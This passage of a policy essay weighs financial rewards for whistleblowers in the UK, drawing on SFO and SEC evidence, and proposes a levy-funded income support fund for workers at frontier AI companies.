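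Eliza Lockhart of the Royal United Services Institute, a think tank, wrote the study that has most influenced the British debate. She compared the UK with the United States and Canada and, according to the law firm Ashurst, found that rewards could make economic crime investigations more effective with appropriate safeguards. Freshfields, another law firm, says she advised against simply copying the American system. Comparing countries cannot easily separate the effect of rewards from that of stronger enforcement or larger fines, so Nick Ephgrave, then director of the Serious Fraud Office, went too far in calling the case for rewards "unanswerable".

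Together, these four studies give fairly good support for rewards in fraud cases, but none of them examined warnings about a dangerous technology where no one had broken the law.

### False reports and delay

The FCA and the Bank of England's regulatory arm rejected rewards in 2014. They worried about malicious and speculative reports, among other things.

The SEC receives many reports that lead nowhere. It got about 27,000 tips in the 2025 fiscal year and about 26,000 in 2026. Two people sent about 12,000 of the 2025 tips, so that year's total greatly exaggerates how many people reported. Fisher notes that fewer than 1% of whistleblowers under some US programmes have received a reward, but many of the unrewarded reports may have been true and either already known to the agency or too minor to pursue.

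Sorting reports could still overwhelm a small office. *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) cites lawyers who say artificial intelligence is leading to a surge of tips. If people can use a chatbot to write a convincing report in five minutes, a British AI safety scheme would need enough specialists to reject bad reports quickly.

A greater concern is that rewards could encourage employees to delay reporting. An employee who learns on Tuesday that her company has lied to investors about a model due for release on Friday could stop the sale by reporting it at once. If she waited six months, investors might lose more, which might increase both the fine and her reward. In 2025 the SEC reduced eight awards for unreasonable delay, though some of those whistleblowers may have waited out of fear. The SFO could do the same, but it would often struggle to establish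 exactly when a whistleblower learned of the wrongdoing.

### Effects inside the company and in court

Jo Mackie, a solicitor quoted in UA.News' *Britain discusses rewards for fraud and bribery whistleblowers*, argues that rewards create a moral hazard and may weaken companies' internal governance. At an AI company, an employee who goes straight to the Serious Fraud Office might leave her managers unaware of a fault they could have fixed quickly.

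The American evidence is mostly reassuring about whether rewards lead insiders to bypass their employers. According to the SEC's earlier annual reports, about three quarters of the award winners who were current or former insiders had raised the problem internally, or understood that supervisors or compliance staff already knew about it. The SEC can increase an award if the claimant reported internally, and in 2025 it did not reduce any award because a claimant had interfered with an internal reporting system. But these figures cover only successful claimants, so they don't show how many other people bypassed their employers. The SFO could also pay more to people who reported internally, as long as it did not penalise those with good reason to think their managers would destroy the evidence.

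A reward could also make a witness less convincing. If the engineer stood to gain £5 million from a conviction, the company's barrister would surely tell the jury. This is a bigger problem for the SFO than for the SEC, which brings civil cases and settles many of them. The SFO could reduce the problem by relying on documents the engineer helped it find, so that the case would depend less on her testimony.

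### Unfairness between informants

A reward based on a fine does not reflect how dangerous the problem was or how much the whistleblower risked. An executive who reports a £200 million fraud could receive £20 million at the lowest usual rate, while a tester who loses her livelihood after warning about a nerve agent receives nothing. Within a single case, the employee who finds the problem may receive a smaller share than a colleague who holds the emails that prove it.

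Some unfairness is acceptable if the aim is to catch fraud, because the SFO needs useful evidence more than it needs to reward courage. But the unfairness becomes a serious problem if ministers treat rewards as a substitute for protection. *Financial Rewards for Whistleblowers in the Fight Against Economic Crime* (2025), a briefing note on Lockhart's research, makes the same point and calls for a wider framework that compensates and protects all whistleblowers. Protect had criticised the government's earlier anti-corruption strategy for suggesting incentives without giving any detail on safeguards.

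National Law Review's *Whistleblower bounties* opposes extending rewards to matters with no direct cash value, such as health and safety, because this would "truly open the floodgates". That fear is reasonable for a scheme covering every workplace in Britain, but less convincing for one limited to a handful of frontier AI companies.

### Support that does not depend on a fine

The Office of the Whistleblower Bill would create a fund to support whistleblowers, according to Chambers' *Anti-Corruption 2026*. One suggestion Grant Thornton collected is to give whistleblowers some financial security while a claim progresses. Both ideas cover workers in every industry and were not designed for AI.

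A fund paid for by a levy on frontier companies could provide income support to their staff and contractors. Once an independent adviser had found a worker's claim credible, the fund could pay her a salary of up to perhaps £60,000 a year until the tribunal decided the case. At the average wait of 59.6 weeks, this would cost up to about £69,000 per person. She would repay it from her compensation if she won.

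This would help a researcher who had missed the deadline for interim relief. It would let her turn down a poor settlement she might otherwise accept to pay the rent, though it would not replace her shares or save her visa. It would also answer employers' complaint that interim relief makes them pay someone who may later lose, because the whole industry would share the cost.

The fund could also pay a fixed reward, say £250,000, for a report that revealed a serious danger the company had hidden. Unlike a share of a fine, this reward would be available even when the company had broken no law, and the worker would gain nothing by waiting for the harm to grow. But someone would have to confirm that the danger was real, and the AI Security Institute cannot force a company to hand over its records. Safety staff might also be tempted to save their best findings for the fund instead of telling the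 team that could fix the problems.

Income support is therefore the better place to start, because lawyers judge every day whether a worker has a credible claim, whereas a fixed reward requires someone to judge how dangerous a model is. Parliament could reconsider fixed rewards once a regulator had the power to inspect the evidence. In the meantime, the SFO scheme is worth having for fraud, including fraud by AI companies, but the government should not count it as an AI safety measure.
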